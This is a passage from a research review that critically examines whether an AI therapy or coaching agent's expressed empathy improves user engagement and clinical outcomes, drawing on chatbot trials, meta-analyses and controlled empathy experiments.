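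Its effect on drinking is less clear. People who had the check-up cut down compared with those on the waiting list, but the two styles did not differ in their overall effect. With about 14 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a useful advantage. Clients whose counsellors confronted them more did drink more over the following year. But the counsellors may have confronted the most reluctant clients hardest, so reverse causation is possible even though the trial was randomised.

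The experiment also compared warmth with confrontation, which is harsher than anything a designer would put into a therapy agent. A neutral counsellor would have been a more useful comparison, because Hanna's alternative to "I'm sorry it was such a hard day" was a polite question about the next walk.

### Treatment without a therapist

The 1980 trial's result for the self-help book was typical. Miller reports that in every study of this kind by his group, clients with a book did about as well on average as clients with a therapist. The review *Treating Problem Drinking* covers five studies that compared a self-help book with treatment by a therapist, probably including some of his group's. In four, both groups cut down their drinking equally. In the fifth, both did better than people who only recorded their drinking while they waited for treatment.

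Online programmes have replaced many of these books. In guided programmes, a human helper supports the user, for instance by answering questions and commenting on exercises, while users of unguided programmes work through the material alone. Nyman and colleagues report in their summary of the research that internet-based CBT has matched face-to-face treatment for several conditions, including phobias and social anxiety, and that unguided programmes also reduce symptoms, sometimes over the long term.

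Programmes with human support often lead to better outcomes than unguided ones, mainly because users frequently fail to complete unguided programmes. Clients also prefer guided programmes, but these cost more and are harder to offer to large numbers of people, so an unguided programme with worse results per user could still help more people in total. Nyman and colleagues caution that online methods may not suit people with more severe problems.

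This pattern fits the idea that contact with a person helps people return and practise, while the exercises work without it. But it doesn't show that empathy is the reason, because a helper also clears up misunderstandings about the exercises and notices when somebody stops responding. Some users may finish a module only because they'd be embarrassed to tell a real person that they hadn't. To find out how much of the benefit comes from feeling understood, researchers would have to compare a warm helper with an equally prompt and competent one who keeps to the task.

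### What carries over to an agent

The treatment requires the same things whoever delivers it, so Hanna could drop out if an agent makes her feel judged, just as she could with a therapist. If she writes that the walks are silly, the agent would do better to ask about the diary, like the CBT therapist, than to defend walking.

In the research on therapists, clients' ratings of empathy predict outcome at least as well as observers' do, so a designer should ask users whether they feel understood, and ask early, before recovery can influence their answers. The accuracy studies suggest that better emotion recognition may add little by itself. A designer also can't expect much from adding reflections to the script, because language models already produce them fluently. The therapist in the diary conversation did something harder when he noticed that the complaint about the diary might be about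 something else.

The spread in success rates among the nine counsellors suggests a risk in deploying an agent widely. Because a poor agent treats all its users in the same way, it can affect many more people than a poor counsellor with a single caseload. If the agent resembles the counsellor with a 25% success rate, its users would, on average, do better with the book.

The size of the correlation, 0.28, does not carry over to conversational agents because it describes differences among human therapists. Their clients believed that a person was listening and may have wanted to justify that person's effort. Hanna may feel no such obligation to software. Techniques that make a human counsellor seem empathic may also fail in an agent. *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2022) found that a motivational-interviewing chatbot seemed no more empathic than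 a neutral one.

The claim that expressed empathy is crucial doesn't carry over to agents either, because it isn't true of behavioural therapy in general. People have cut down their drinking with a book and reduced their anxiety with an unguided programme. A therapy agent should therefore have to outperform a good self-help book or a plain online course that teaches the same exercises. The Woebot trial was a weaker test because its comparison ebook contained no CBT.

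## Bond, continued use and symptoms in therapy agents

Unlike a self-help book, a therapy agent can ask a user how she is, respond to her answer and check later whether she did the exercise she chose. These abilities might help it do better than the book, and they give it many occasions to express empathy. Researchers have measured how attached users become to such agents, how much they use them and whether their symptoms ease, but it is much harder to tell what the empathy contributed to these outcomes.

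### How an agent runs a session

Woebot's conversations took about five to ten minutes a day. They began with a question about the user's mood, and the answer determined what came next. Suppose Hanna tells a similar agent that she feels low and skipped her walk because walks are pointless. The agent might say, "That sounds discouraging, especially after you'd planned it," before introducing a technique.

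CBT therapists call planned activities like Hanna's walks behavioural activation. The agent could suggest something smaller, such as ten minutes round the block. Or it could use cognitive restructuring to work on her thought that walks are pointless, asking why she thinks so, whether any walk has ever helped, and how she might put the thought more realistically. She and the agent then agree on a day and a time, and the agent asks that day how it went. Michael Heinz, one of the makers of the agent Therabot, wants agents to help during the exercises too. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports his example of a patient who leaves a therapy session with an assignment and takes the chatbot along.

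Developers keep agents on this course in different ways. Woebot followed a script. Wysa, a similar app, used AI to interpret what users typed, but at the time of the study described below it replied with text written by its makers. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) tested agents that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In these agents, one component planned the treatment, and another checked each reply against the treatment protocol before the user saw it.

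The acknowledgement often takes only a sentence, and a designer could delete it without breaking the rest of the session. But the agent also has to understand why Hanna skipped the walk in order to choose the right exercise. A shorter walk makes sense if she was exhausted, but if she was afraid of meeting a neighbour, the agent should work on the fear. An agent can convincingly tell her that it understands and still suggest the wrong exercise.

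### Do users bond with agents?

Woebot's makers surveyed users about their working alliance with the chatbot in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (2021). Three to five days after people signed up, Woebot invited them to fill in the WAI-SR, a short questionnaire on the working alliance, with "Woebot" in place of "therapist". On a scale of 1 to 5, the 36,070 people in the analysis gave average scores of 3.36 overall, 3.84 for bond, 3.25 for agreement on goals and 2.99 for agreement on tasks.

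Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, asked 1,205 Wysa users the same questions within five days of installation. All of them had reported symptoms of depression or anxiety. Their average was 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond. Both teams compared their results with scores that patients in other studies had given to human therapists:

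| Treatment | People who answered | Average bond score |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 36,070 | 3.84 |
| Wysa | 1,205 | 3.98 |
| Individual therapy for outpatients | 88 | 4.00 |
| Group CBT | 26 | 3.80 |
| Psychotherapy for depression | 24 | 3.60 |
| CBT for depression, partly online | 73 | 4.10 |

The agents' scores fall within the human range, but the comparison is loose. The outpatients and the group CBT patients answered after two to eight weeks of therapy, while the agents' users answered after a few days of use. The 26 people in group CBT were being treated for tinnitus. Neither team tested the differences statistically, and participants were not randomly assigned to an agent or a therapist.

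It is also unclear what the bond score means when the bond is with a program. The four bond items cover whether Woebot likes, appreciates, respects and cares about the user, but not whether it understands her, so a high score is not quite the same as perceived empathy. Both agents scored highest on mutual respect (4.20 for Woebot and 4.40 for Wysa), though some users may have agreed with that item simply because the program had never been rude to them. Both agents scored lowest (2.53 and 2.92) on whether the sessions had made it clearer how the user could change. After a few days, people liked the agents more than they felt helped by them. This may be weak evidence about the agents, since few people learn how to change in five days.

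Encouragingly for therapy, Woebot users with more severe depressive symptoms reported almost as strong a bond as other users. Those with the highest possible symptom score rated their bond 3.78.

However, only about one in five of the 177,212 people who could have taken part in the Woebot study completed the questionnaires in time. If the others had scored the bond at 3.0, the middle of the scale, the average for everyone would have been about 3.2, below the 3.45 that the researchers counted as high. The 3.0 is a guess, but people who had lost interest in the app by the third day probably didn't feel very close to it.

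The Wysa study lost even more people. Beatty and colleagues invited 67,215 new users and ended up with 1,205, although some of the rest were ineligible because they had no symptoms. Three days later, 226 of the 1,205 answered again. Their averages were slightly higher, at 3.75 overall and 4.05 for the bond. The difference was not statistically significant, although the abstract describes it as an improvement over time. Those who answered twice were also among the more active users, with about seven conversations in two weeks.

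Both studies came from the companies that made the agents. Four of the Woebot study's five authors worked for Woebot's maker and held stock options, and the fifth had received fees from it. The other paper lists Wysa's maker among its affiliations. In both studies the agent itself asked the questions, so a user who didn't think Woebot cared about her had to tell Woebot that.

Beatty and colleagues also searched users' conversations for key phrases, which avoids the questionnaire's leading wording. They found 212 people who had thanked Wysa or expressed affection, 87 who had addressed it as they would a person, and 15 who had complained that it misunderstood or repeated itself. Some of the thanks may have been politeness. But one user told Wysa that it went out of its way to help even though it had no emotions, so she evidently valued the help without believing that Wysa had feelings.

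In *Examining the Effects of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With a Virtual Agent*, Frischholz, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) measured the bond over two sessions. In a laboratory, 35 people in Japan spoke with an animated character twice, a week apart. The character helped them find a negative thought and weigh how realistic it was. The average bond rose from about 3.2 to 3.5 on the five-point scale between the first session and the second. The evidence for this rise is weaker than the researchers suggest, because its p-value of 0.03 would have missed the 0.008 threshold they set for their main hypotheses.

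Participants' distress fell during each conversation, but by the start of the second session it had almost returned to its original level. On a 24-point scale, it was 6.9 before the first session, 4.5 after it and 6.1 before the second. Frischholz and colleagues had added phrases to the script that validated what participants said, because earlier research linked empathic replies to a better user experience. They didn't compare the new script with the old one, which had also reduced distress in an earlier experiment.

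### Do symptoms improve?

Much of the early reputation of therapy agents came from a 2017 trial in which Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared Woebot with an ebook. One participant said Woebot "felt like a real person that showed concern", but the researchers did not measure the working alliance. Woebot's makers later proposed that the bond might explain how digital treatments work and called for research on it. By the time they closed the consumer app, researchers had moved on to agents that generate their own replies.

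Heinz, a psychiatrist, and the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, at Dartmouth College in 2019. Their 2025 trial was the first to show clinical results for a chatbot of this kind. It lasted a month and had 210 participants, according to the review *The Digital Mirror*. The researchers randomly assigned people with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or to a waiting list.

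Therabot users improved more than people on a waiting list in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorder risk (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*). Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, or about 13 minutes a day, and rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

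This is a substantial benefit, but a waiting list is an easy comparison. People on it get no exercises and no attention, and they know their treatment hasn't started. Therabot could have helped through its CBT techniques, six hours of attention to one's own problems, the expectation of getting better, or empathy. The lab that built Therabot also led the trial (Geisel News, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, 2026).

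Two trials from 2026 had less impressive results. In one, Hlynsson and colleagues assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder to a CBT agent, a psychodynamic agent or a waiting list. The psychodynamic agent encouraged users to notice feelings they avoid and patterns they repeat in relationships. After four weeks, social anxiety had fallen in all three groups. On a 68-point scale, the CBT group was 2 points better off than the waiting list and the psychodynamic group was 5 points better off, but neither difference was statistically significant. A month later the differences had grown to 6 and 8 points, and only the psychodynamic group's was significant. With 34 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

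Users of both agents nevertheless rated their working relationship with the agent, or alliance, highly, at about 22 out of 30 in the first week and 25 in the fourth, even though neither agent had a demonstrable advantage over waiting by the end of treatment. Hlynsson and colleagues found that users with a stronger alliance tended to have fewer symptoms afterwards, but the link was not significant (p = 0.09), and with 38 people the analysis could reliably detect only very large effects. The analysis also used the fourth-week alliance score, which could reflect improvement that had already happened.

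In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human-delivered therapy and removed the effect of the source label. They recruited 90 anxious young adults in China. One group had two hour-long text sessions a week with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. A second group had the same number of sessions with trained psychology and psychiatry students, but believed they were also talking to an AI. A third group had no treatment.

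Anxiety fell by 3.6 points on a 21-point scale with the students and by 1.9 points with the chatbot, but neither group ended up significantly better than the untreated one. Participants felt that the students had helped them more, by almost one standard deviation. In interviews, they described the chatbot as formulaic and less able to pick up on emotions. They also found the students better at two CBT skills, identifying irrational beliefs and suggesting new ways to see things. The gap in perceived benefit could therefore come from empathy, technique or both. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its shortcomings may be out of date.

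Overall, agents did better than comparison conditions in trials, at least for depression. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 randomised trials with 5,686 participants. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.55 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions did, so a randomly chosen chatbot user would have improved more than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 65% of the time. For anxiety, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 57%. At later follow-ups, the benefit for depression shrank to 0.32 and the benefit for anxiety was no longer significant. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low or very low, partly because participants usually knew which treatment they were getting.

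*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a separate meta-analysis, is less favourable on anxiety. It gives a benefit of 0.40 for depression across ten studies, but practically none for anxiety across eight.

In Gong's analysis, the benefit held up against active comparisons, at least for depression, where the effect was 0.60 against active comparisons and 0.49 against passive ones. But "active" covered anything from another treatment to usual care or attention alone, so the figure does not mean that agents beat a good CBT book.

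Gong and colleagues also compared types of chatbot. Those that followed fixed rules reduced depression about as much as those that used AI to interpret messages or generate replies (0.59 and 0.52), and the difference was not significant. If empathic fluency were the main reason chatbots help, the AI-based agents should have done better. The comparison is between trials rather than within them, so other differences between the trials could have hidden an advantage. Still, it suggests that an agent with a limited stock of sympathetic phrases can provide much of the benefit.

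### Do people keep using them?

Participants in Gong's trials used their chatbot on an average of about 13 days out of 28, and 22% dropped out. The share who completed the programme ranged from 2.8% to 94%, mostly because the studies defined and encouraged completion differently.

A strong alliance didn't prevent people from leaving the Swedish trial. After four weeks, 22 of the 68 people with an agent didn't complete the main questionnaire, compared with 5 of the 34 on the waiting list. Some may have kept using the agent and only skipped the questions, but Hlynsson and colleagues couldn't check because the app encrypted all messages on users' phones and kept no central log. People on the waiting list also had a reason to stay, since they were still due to receive treatment.

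Some participants said they were frustrated when the agent forgot what they had told it or repeated exercises. One wanted it to limit daily use because it kept replying no matter what, which became overwhelming. Users therefore do not always want to use an agent more.

Beatty and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who used Wysa heavily improved more than those who used it little. But some of the light users may have stopped opening the app because they were too depressed to continue.

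### Strong empathy, weaker technique

Ratings of the sessions give a better idea of what agents do well. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues scored complete CBT sessions in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (2026). Dolan (2026) describes the study in more detail in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism, each had one 30-minute session with a chatbot. A second language model tracked the conversation and the time, and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to understanding the problem, applying a technique and finishing politely.

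Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors use to judge human therapists. A score of 40 out of 66 counts as competent, and the chatbot reached it in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies. The difference was statistically significant for the 18 studies together, but not for the six that the researchers judged high quality.

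The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills, including communicating empathy and validating feelings, but worse on skills specific to CBT. It had trouble identifying the beliefs that mattered most, guiding students to their own insights and adapting the exercise to the person.

This combination seems odd, because a therapist who understands a client well should find it easier to choose the right exercise. The raters may have mainly scored expressed empathy, which would explain it. "That must be exhausting" fits nearly anyone who says they are tired, but choosing between a shorter walk and work on a fear of the neighbours requires knowing why Hanna stayed at home. The raters also knew they were judging an AI, and had to apply a scale designed for recordings to written text.

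Other evaluations show a similar pattern. In *TherapyGym* (2026), eight language models played the therapist for ten simulated patients, and another model scored the conversations on a cognitive therapy scale. All the models did best on understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, and all struggled with setting an agenda and assigning homework. Each conversation had only five turns per side, which leaves little room for homework, and the scoring model may overrate empathy written by language models.

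*A Large Language Model-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that delivers behavioural activation, the treatment Hanna is getting. Clinical experts judged its sessions with simulated users and found that it followed the protocol satisfactorily but had a critical gap in its clinical reasoning. In an older comparison reported by Psychiatric News (2025), 75 mental health professionals read transcripts of a psychiatrist and of GPT-3.5 treating the same role-played patient, without knowing that one therapist was an AI. Of these professionals, 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful, and 16% gave the AI that rating.

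Empathy without technique may not be therapy, at least not behavioural therapy. Suppose that when Hanna wrote that walks were pointless, the agent had told her this was an understandable way to feel after such a week and wished her a restful evening. She might feel well understood, but without the walk she would not find out whether her belief was true. Depression tends to keep people at home, where little happens that could lift their mood, and the walk is meant to break this pattern. Herbener is similarly concerned that language models tend to affirm users too much, since the ability to challenge a client's beliefs may be important for change.

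In the Swedish trial, the psychodynamic agent did at least as well as the CBT agent, which a follower of Rogers could cite as evidence that an empathic listener is sometimes enough. But the psychodynamic agent also had a technique, steering users towards particular feelings and patterns, so the trial compared two methods and did not test empathic listening alone.

Users can also value an agent's techniques when they find its empathy mediocre. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* (Stefaniak, Gabor-Siatkowska and colleagues, 2026) tested Terabot, a Polish agent unrelated to Therabot, with 35 hospital patients. Terabot talked with them about anger, shame and fear, and taught short exercises based on CBT. Patients found the exercises useful, especially the relaxation techniques, but gave only moderate ratings to its empathy and emotional understanding.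 The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the exercises worked.

### Why these studies don't isolate empathy

To credit an improvement to empathy, researchers need groups that differ in empathy and in little else. Some 2026 trials came closer to this than the ones with only a waiting list. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. So, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, compared an online CBT course that included AI feedback with the same course without it and with a waiting list, in a trial with 1,187 people. Even in these trials, other things varied along with empathy:

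| Trial | Comparison | What differed besides empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Ebook without CBT | CBT exercises, check-ins, mood charts |
| Heinz and colleagues | Waiting list | Exercises, attention, expectations |
| Hlynsson and colleagues | Waiting list, or another type of therapy | Exercises, attention and expectations, or the method of therapy |
| Huang and colleagues | Students posing as an AI, or no treatment | Skill in CBT and speed of reply, or the whole treatment |
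| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT, or questionnaires only | The method of therapy, or the whole treatment |
| So and colleagues | The same course without AI feedback, or a waiting list | Advice in the feedback, or the whole course |

ChatGPT is a demanding comparison for a therapy chatbot, but it also writes warm replies. If users find the two equally empathic, any difference in their symptoms would come from the therapy and would not show whether empathy helps. In the trial of the online course, the AI feedback was meant to both show empathy and give advice, so any benefit could have come from the advice.

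Comparing users of the same agent doesn't solve this problem, because users who feel better understood may recover faster for other reasons, as in the studies of human therapy.

The people who answer questions about the bond are also mostly those who have stayed. Someone who finds the agent cold and deletes it on the second day never fills in a questionnaire on the fifth. An agent could therefore drive away everyone who felt misunderstood and still get excellent bond scores. Researchers would then miss the effect designers care about, that poor empathy makes people leave. They would have to ask everyone after the first conversation how well understood they felt, and then follow up the people who never came back.

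## Experiments that vary only the agent's empathy

A few research teams have built agents that differ roughly as Hanna's neutral and empathic replies did, and compared their users' outcomes. Such a trial can show what perceived empathy does only if users perceived one agent as more empathic, so that is the first thing to check.

### An exercise coach in three versions

Li and colleagues ran three versions of their WhatsApp exercise coach, all on GPT-4o, to vary only its empathy. They told the Non-Empathetic version not to express empathy. They told the Standard version to be empathic but left the wording to GPT-4o. The Empathetic version had the Standard instructions plus the module that copies how clinicians respond to patients.

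All three versions began with a session of motivational interviewing and an exercise plan. Every 48 hours, the participant got a reminder to check in. The coach then asked how the last two days had been, whether the participant had done the agreed activity and how it felt. Li and colleagues chose questions that might lead people to admit a failure, to give the module something to respond to.

Each participant used one version a week for three weeks, then repeated the cycle. Three groups started at different points in the cycle. Comparing each person with herself makes better use of a small sample, but her impression of one week's coach can affect how she rates the next. After each chat, participants reported their recent step counts and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they intended to follow the advice, how confident they were that they could (self-efficacy) and how useful the advice was.

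Of the 33 people who started, 16 left before they had used all three versions. Li and colleagues also excluded three who filled in the surveys inconsistently and one whose set-up had gone wrong. The remaining 13 were mostly women in their twenties. Their averages were:

| Measure | Non-Empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
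| Self-efficacy | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the Empathetic coach had the lowest average on all three ratings.

Participants hardly noticed the manipulation. In a weekly survey they rated the Empathetic coach slightly more empathetic than the Non-Empathetic one (4.96 against 4.62), a difference well within chance. Some gave the Non-Empathetic coach the highest empathy rating. In interviews afterwards, one participant hadn't thought the study was about empathy, and another didn't care about it because the point was to exercise more. The coaches did differ in how much empathy they expressed, though. Li and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score 237 of the conversations, and the Non-Empathetic coach scored clearly lower than the other two on all three dimensions of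 empathy.

The evidence in favour of empathy comes from changes over time. Intention to follow the advice and self-efficacy both changed more favourably with the Empathetic coach than with the Non-Empathetic one, by 0.011 points per day (p = .031 and p = .047). Over six weeks, this adds up to almost half a point on a five-point scale. But because the Empathetic coach's average intention score was the lowest of the three, most of this gain must have been catching up. Li and colleagues also tested several measures, and neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two tests.

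Participants' step counts increased during the study whichever version they used. They credited the regular check-ins, and one felt "pressured to do something" because the coach would ask again, which Hanna's neutral agent could also do.

Eighteen people did not complete the six weeks. Nine of them had their last conversation with the Non-Empathetic coach, six with the Standard one and three with the Empathetic one. If the version made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that people are less likely to give up on an empathic coach.

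### Can empathy work without being noticed?

Li and colleagues think the empathic replies influenced people who didn't consciously register them. They draw on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which holds that people can be persuaded either by weighing arguments (the central route) or by responding to cues, such as a warm tone, without examining them (the peripheral route). A participant on the peripheral route might take the coach's advice more seriously because it sounds kind, and still say that all the versions seemed alike. Most of the 106 people who answered the recruitment survey preferred a direct coach to an empathetic one, so participants may not have been looking for empathy.

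This reading weakens the claim that agents succeed when users perceive them as empathetic. The usual explanation is that the agent's words work by making the user feel understood. If Li and colleagues are right, the words can affect motivation directly, and users' reports of feeling understood don't explain the effect. Designers would still have a reason to write empathic replies, but asking users about empathy wouldn't show whether the replies worked. Li and colleagues conclude that such ratings may underestimate the effect of empathy.

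The effect may simply not exist, since participants didn't notice it and it appeared in only two of many comparisons. The Standard coach is also hard to fit into the peripheral account. Gemini's assessment showed no significant difference in empathy between the Standard and Empathetic versions, so if a warm tone were enough, the Standard coach should have shown a reliable advantage over time, but it didn't.

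The module may have helped through something other than warmth. It often tells the coach to ask a practical question. If the coach asks Hanna whether ten minutes would be easier, she may become more confident because the plan is now easier. Li and colleagues also note that the Empathetic coach may have lengthened conversations by prompting further discussion.

Li and colleagues also found that participants gave somewhat higher ratings after conversations that Gemini had scored as warmer. The strongest correlation was 0.25, between warmth and the usefulness of the advice. This evidence is also inconclusive, because keener participants may both give higher ratings and draw warmer replies.

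### A contrast that users notice

Other researchers have had the same difficulty making one version seem more empathic. A study by He and colleagues randomly assigned 153 smokers, most of them students, to one of two scripted chatbots, both called Roby. One used motivational interviewing. When a smoker said he smoked within five minutes of waking, it replied, "You feel that cigarettes help you to start your day." The neutral Roby repeated his answer or said something like "Got it, let's move on." Each participant had two short sessions about five minutes apart.

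The reflections made no significant difference to perceived empathy (3.46 against 3.35 on a five-point scale), self-rated engagement or the working alliance. Participants' motivation to quit rose by a similar amount with both chatbots, from an average of 6.1 to 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. For how well Roby followed the principles of motivational interviewing, participants gave the neutral version 3.50 and the version with reflections 3.72. A polite chatbot that asks about someone's smoking and doesn't argue may already seem considerate.

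The researchers then sharpened the contrast in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024), comparing a Roby that used motivational interviewing with a confrontational one that challenged smokers' excuses and gave them unsolicited advice. This time the 229 participants noticed a difference in empathy, rating the motivational Roby 3.59 and the confrontational one 2.94 after two sessions, a gap of about 0.64 standard deviations. They were also more satisfied with the motivational version and reported a stronger alliance with it.

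The effect on intention to quit was much smaller. Participants who had talked to the motivational Roby averaged 6.26 out of 10, and those who had talked to the confrontational one averaged 5.91, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. A small effect is expected if empathy influences intention through several weakly linked steps. In an exploratory analysis, intention rose more between the first and second sessions in the motivational group, by 0.55 points against 0.22 (p = .007). Self-efficacy rose significantly only in the motivational group, but it still ended slightly lower there than in the confrontational group.

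As in the 1993 trial with problem drinkers, the comparison was with a confrontational style, not a neutral one. It all took place in a single sitting, and nobody checked whether participants smoked less afterwards. Research on AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing has the same gap, as only five of the 15 studies reviewed in *New Doc on the Block* reported direct behavioural outcomes.

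A chatbot can also generate its reflections instead of following a script. Li and colleagues cite a study by Brown and colleagues in which a chatbot that generated its own reflections improved smokers' readiness and confidence to quit more, in the short term, than a version without them. A generated reflection can respond to exactly what the smoker wrote, so it can help by being more relevant as well as more empathic.

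Alazraki, Ghachem and colleagues (2022), in *An Empathetic AI Coach for Self-Attachment Therapy*, report a much larger rise in perceived empathy. In self-attachment therapy, the user plays both a caring adult and her own childhood self, and the adult learns to comfort the child. An earlier agent for this therapy had followed fixed rules. For the new one, 200 crowd workers rewrote 45 stock phrases to sound empathic towards someone who was sad, angry, anxious or happy. The software split these rewritings into sentences and recombined them into thousands of new ones. For each turn, it scored 15 candidates and chose the one with the highest total:

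score = empathy + 0.75 × fluency + 2 × novelty

Each component runs from 0 to 1, so novelty (how much a reply differs from what the agent has said before) counted twice as much as empathy.

Sixteen people who already knew the therapy talked to the agent at least four times over five days. Fourteen agreed that its main character, Kai, displayed empathy, and 11 found the conversation engaging. In a previous trial of the rule-based version, only 20% of participants had found the agent empathic and 30% had found it engaging. But the two trials had different participants, without random assignment. The new agent was also better at recognising emotions, repeated itself less and let users choose between characters. Any of these changes could have made it more engaging. Alazraki and colleagues did not measure whether users felt better after the five days.

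### Closer to the coach, but no more exercise

In the early 2000s, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard built Laura, an animated exercise adviser, to test whether a relationship with a computer character could help people exercise. Laura talked with users on their home computers for about ten minutes a day. Users picked their replies from menus, so the designers could write a fitting response to each one. If a user chose "I'm not feeling so great", Laura said she was sorry to hear that.

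The researchers compared this relational Laura with a version that gave the same exercise advice without the empathy, small talk, humour or references to earlier conversations, and with a programme that had no Laura. Of the 101 people who started, 89 completed the month. The relational Laura's users liked her more and reported a stronger bond, though not more agreement on goals or tasks. At the end, 69% of them chose a sentimental goodbye ("Take care Laura, I'll miss you"), compared with 35% of the other Laura's users. More of the relational Laura's users also wanted to continue working with her.

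Users of the relational Laura did not exercise more than users of the plain one. All the groups became more active during the month, and the differences between them were not significant. In the last part of the programme, the relational group averaged about 9,500 steps a day and the plain group about 10,400. Li and colleagues cite a later trial by Bickmore's team in which older adults walked more with an automated exercise coach, but that trial tested the whole coach and did not isolate the effect of empathy.

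In Cohen Rodrigues, de Buisonjé and colleagues' *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change* (2024), making a scripted coach warmer did not even strengthen participants' bond with it. For three weeks, 121 young adults received the same daily exercises from a coach meant to raise their step counts. Some had a coach that used relational cues such as empathy, humour, small talk and remarks about itself, some had one with visual cues such as a human portrait and emoticons, some had one with both, and some had one with neither.

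People whose coach used only relational cues completed the daily conversation on a median of 16 days out of 21, compared with 14 for those with the plain coach, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .45). Ratings of the working alliance didn't differ significantly either. With visual cues, the median fell to six or seven days. Cohen Rodrigues and colleagues had not told participants whether the coach was a person, and they suspect that the human portrait raised expectations that a scripted program couldn't meet.

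Participants who reported a stronger alliance completed more days (a standardised coefficient of 0.38). A survey alone would have found only this correlation, which doesn't establish that a bond keeps people engaged, because people who are enthusiastic about walking may both like the coach and answer it every day. The alliance scores also came only from the 80 people who filled in the final questionnaire, so many of those who had given up are missing.

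One experiment did find a behavioural advantage for the more empathic agent. *Embodied conversational agents for health* (2023), from Macquarie University in Australia, compares an empathic and a neutral version of Alex, an animated health coach. The empathic version changed users' behaviour more in the direction it recommended. Its relational cues also included polite wording and social conversation, so empathy may not explain the whole difference. Alex's animation may also matter, since Cohen Rodrigues and colleagues suspect that a text-only coach has more trouble building a relationship because it can't use gestures or facial expressions. That explanation fits the Alex result and the bond with Laura, but not Laura's failure to get people to exercise more.

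### Four weeks with a warmer model

These trials are small, and the largest one with a similar aim has a very different design. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Instead of telling the model to be warm, the researchers changed its internal activity. They trained a "steering vector", a pattern of activity associated with seeking a relationship, and either added it to the model at varying strengths or subtracted it. Adding the vector made the model friendlier and more personal, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. Participants couldn't easily undo this by asking the model to behave differently, as they might with written instructions.

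The manipulation changed more than empathy, because the warm versions joked, showed emotions, talked about themselves and claimed experiences. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

On scales from 0 to 100, users of the warm versions rated themselves 10.3 points better understood than users of the cold ones did, and rated their agent 7.4 points more engaging but no more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points). The engagement advantage shrank from 11 points after the first session to four by the twentieth, because people grew used to the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Ratings of feeling understood fell for everyone during the month, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. The most popular model was only moderately warm.

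These are ratings of engagement. The study set how often participants chatted, so it couldn't show whether warmth makes people return to an app when nobody expects them to.

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks and combined them into one emotional health score. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny effect on emotional health, at least for this kind of agent and these users. People were in a slightly better mood just after talking to a warm version, but this too faded over the weeks.

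The agent taught no therapy exercises, though, and most participants weren't seeking treatment. In the chain from empathy to recovery, warmth helps by getting people to practise something that works, so a warm therapy agent could still do better than a cold one if its warmth leads more people to do the exercises.

Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations, which might be expected to make users feel closer to it. These participants clearly noticed the model's memory, but found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful.

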